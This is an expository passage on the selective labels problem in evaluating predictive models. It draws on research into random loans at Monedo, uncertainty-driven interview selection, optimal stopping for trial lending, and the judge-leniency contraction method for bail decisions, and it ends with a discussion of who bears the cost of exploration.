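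Selection can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Schnabel and colleagues showed this by comparing two sets of predictions on simulated film ratings. Both sets wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of films, but the true rating of those films was one star in the first set and four in the second. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second, so the second was about four times better. But the simulated users, like real ones, seldom rated films they disliked, and a one-star film was 64 times less likely to get a rating than a four-star film. Measured only on the ratings users gave, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look about 16 times better. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its true probability of being given recovered the right figures.

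### Loans granted at random

Granting loans at random loses much more money than recommending songs at random, and few lenders do it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one that did, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% fell behind on repayments for at least three months in a row. Monedo also granted 1,967 loans at random, and 66% of those borrowers fell behind. The records of accepted applicants therefore understated the risk of lending to everyone by about 27 points, and the margin of error on the 66% figure is only about 2 points.

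Most of Monedo's refusals were probably right. It had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random borrowers were typical of applicants, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, and the rest would have repaid.

The bias did less damage to the model's ranking of applicants than to the average. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans. If it had accepted the safest 20% to 40% of those borrowers, about 23.9% of them would have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this to 22.1% with a method that adds some rejected applicants to the training data:

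1. Drop the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. Have a simple model guess who would have repaid, and keep only its most confident guesses, with more defaults than repayments.
3. Train a more powerful model on the accepted applicants and these guesses.
4. Repeat until the results stop improving.

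A cruder method, which counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, raised the default rate to 31.4%, even though most of those applicants probably would have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine corrections, and five ranked worse overall than making no correction. They warn that tests on accepted applicants give misleading results, so without the random loans they could not have reliably told which corrections helped.

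The bias had a larger effect on estimates of how well a model would work. When the researchers tested models only on accepted applicants, their estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.12. They reduced this error to 0.01 by including rejected applicants in the test. They drew a random outcome for each one, based on the default risk predicted by an existing scoring model, and averaged the results over many draws. In simulations, this method worked less well when the predicted risks were inaccurate, but still better than ignoring rejected applicants.

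Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that better training gains a lender $2.97 per loan, and that better evaluation gains $29.27 because it helps the lender decide how many applicants to accept. They assumed that the average loan is $375 and that lenders lose half of what defaulters owe.

Their profit formula also gives a rough cost for the random loans. At the assumed interest rate of 17.33%, a borrower owes $440. With 66% defaulting, the lender gets back an average of 0.34 × $440 + 0.66 × $220, or about $295. It loses $80 per loan, or about $158,000 on all 1,967. Recovering that would take about 53,000 later loans at a gain of $2.97 each, or about 5,400 at $29.27. The real cost may have been lower, because the assumed loan terms come from US statistics, and with them even Monedo's ordinary loans would have lost $21 each.

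### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

Testing a decision with an interview costs less than testing it with a loan. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large US company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its screeners rejected 95% of applicants from their applications alone, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed. It couldn't know how many of the rejected applicants it would have hired if it had interviewed them.

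The researchers compared the screeners with two models, both of which predicted the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. One chose the applicants with the highest predictions, so it favoured people like those who had succeeded before. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose the model gives one applicant a 12% chance with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another an 8% chance with an uncertainty of 6 points. Their scores are about 16 and 20, so the second applicant gets the interview. Whatever the result, the model will then be less uncertain about similar applicants.

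| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model using predictions only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models did much better than the screeners. Adding the bonus led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than using predictions alone, but the company would have interviewed many more people from groups it had seldom interviewed.

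The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because Li and colleagues replayed old applications and knew the outcomes only for people whom the screeners had interviewed. They estimated the rest with inverse propensity weighting, which assumes that screeners didn't act on information missing from the data. They could check this assumption because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners approved far more people than others. If screeners could spot strengths that the data didn't record, the strictest ones should have chosen better interviewees, but the people they chose were no more likely to be hired.

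The evidence that the benefits of exploration outweigh its downsides is weaker. Over the 16-month test, the model with the bonus showed no clear advantage from what it had learned, although by the end its choices were about as good as the other model's. It could learn only from applicants whom the screeners had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and the screeners had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. In a simulation where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily, the model with the bonus learned of the change much sooner than the other model. In simulations where minority applicants' chances fell, it came to select far fewer of them.

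### When to stop exploring

The bonus for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) proves a related result. In the simplest case, where a lender treats all applicants alike, the best policy is to keep lending while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold that rises as labels accumulate.

Suppose a loan earns $20 if the borrower repays and loses $80 otherwise, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. If three of the first four borrowers repay, the estimated rate is 75%, but the true rate could easily be 90%, so the lender should make more loans to find out. If 300 of the first 400 repay, the estimate is still 75%, but the true rate is very probably below 80%, so the lender should stop lending.

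The value of making trial loans depends on how many applicants will come later. Suppose the lender thinks a new group is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%. A loan to this group loses $5 on average, so 20 trial loans cost about $100. If the lender continues only when at least 16 of the 20 repay, it will make the right decision about 95% of the time. After subtracting its cost, the trial gains about $4,200 on average if there are 1,000 later applicants, but loses about $14 if there are only 20.

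When applicants fall into several groups, Wei's policy applies a separate threshold to each. A lender can also accept people at random, with a probability that rises with their score but is never zero. The lender then knows every applicant's exact probability of acceptance, which makes later weighting much more reliable. Very low probabilities still make the estimates unstable.

### Lenient and strict judges

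A court can't release defendants at random to see who comes back. But different judges make different decisions about similar people, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses those differences in a method called contraction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the same idea to bail decisions in New York City, where the choice of judge depends largely on who is working that day. It works as follows:

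1. Group judges by how often they release defendants, comparing only judges who worked in the same court at about the same time.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The court knows whether each of them came back.
3. Rank these defendants by the model's predicted risk and remove the riskiest, as if the model had jailed them, until the release rate matches that of stricter judges.
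4. Count the missed court dates among the rest and compare them with the number among defendants whom the stricter judges released.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss a court date. A stricter judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 760, and 105 miss one. To match the stricter judge's 760 releases, the model removes the 70 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 830. If 30 of those 70 missed a court date, 90 of the remaining 760 did, which is 15 fewer than for the stricter judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because the model chooses only among defendants who were released, and their outcomes are known.

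In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Stricter judges jailed an average of 13.0 percentage points more and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that jailing the same number of extra people in order of a model's predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. With the model, judges could have matched the 18.7% reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more.

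The method depends on lenient and strict judges seeing similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. They found no systematic relation between a judge's leniency and defendants' recorded characteristics, but they could not check unrecorded ones.

Lenient judges might also be unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants from things not in the records, such as behavior in court. The people they release would then be safer than they look on paper, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this, but the comparison still tests the model only in combination with lenient judges.

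Contraction provides no information about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, which limits what it can show about a policy that would release some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges because the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released.

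Some studies use judges' leniency as an instrumental variable to learn about borderline people, whose outcome depended on which judge they got. This usually requires stricter judges to be stricter with every kind of person, at least on average. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example where this fails. Among 600 negligent and 400 careful people, one judge finds 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful liable, for a total of 59%. Another finds 55% and 45% liable, for a total of 51%. The first judge finds more people liable overall but is much more lenient with careful people, so comparing the totals could be misleading. Li and colleagues also used this method, and checked that strict and lenient screeners seemed to prefer similar applicants.

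The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed New York City bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. His analysis doesn't show that most judges make such mistakes.

### Who pays for exploration

Exploration can harm the people it is tried on. Two thirds of the borrowers Monedo accepted at random fell behind on their loans, and some may have been left with debts and a damaged credit record. If a court released defendants at random, some of the harm would fall on victims who had no say in the experiment. A lender's bonus for uncertainty also favours unusual applicants, so people from under-represented groups would get more of the loans and might have more of the defaults.

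But refusing people also does harm that the records don't show. Of every 1,000 applicants whom Monedo turned down, between 160 and 270 would probably have repaid, but they had no way to prove it. The applicants whom the hiring company would have hired if it had interviewed them had no way to prove themselves either. If a lender never tests its refusals, the people it wrongly turns down bear the consequences.

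Exploration is easiest to justify when it gives people something they asked for and failure would do them little harm. An extra interview meets that standard. A loan might, if the lender keeps it small and doesn't pursue people who can't repay. Random release from jail does not meet it, so researchers rely on differences between judges instead.

A random audit of a spam filter or a chatbot raises much less of an ethical problem, because it needn't change what any user receives. It mainly requires annotators' time and care to protect private messages. A company that can afford to retrain such a model several times a day can probably also afford to have people check 1,000 random outputs.
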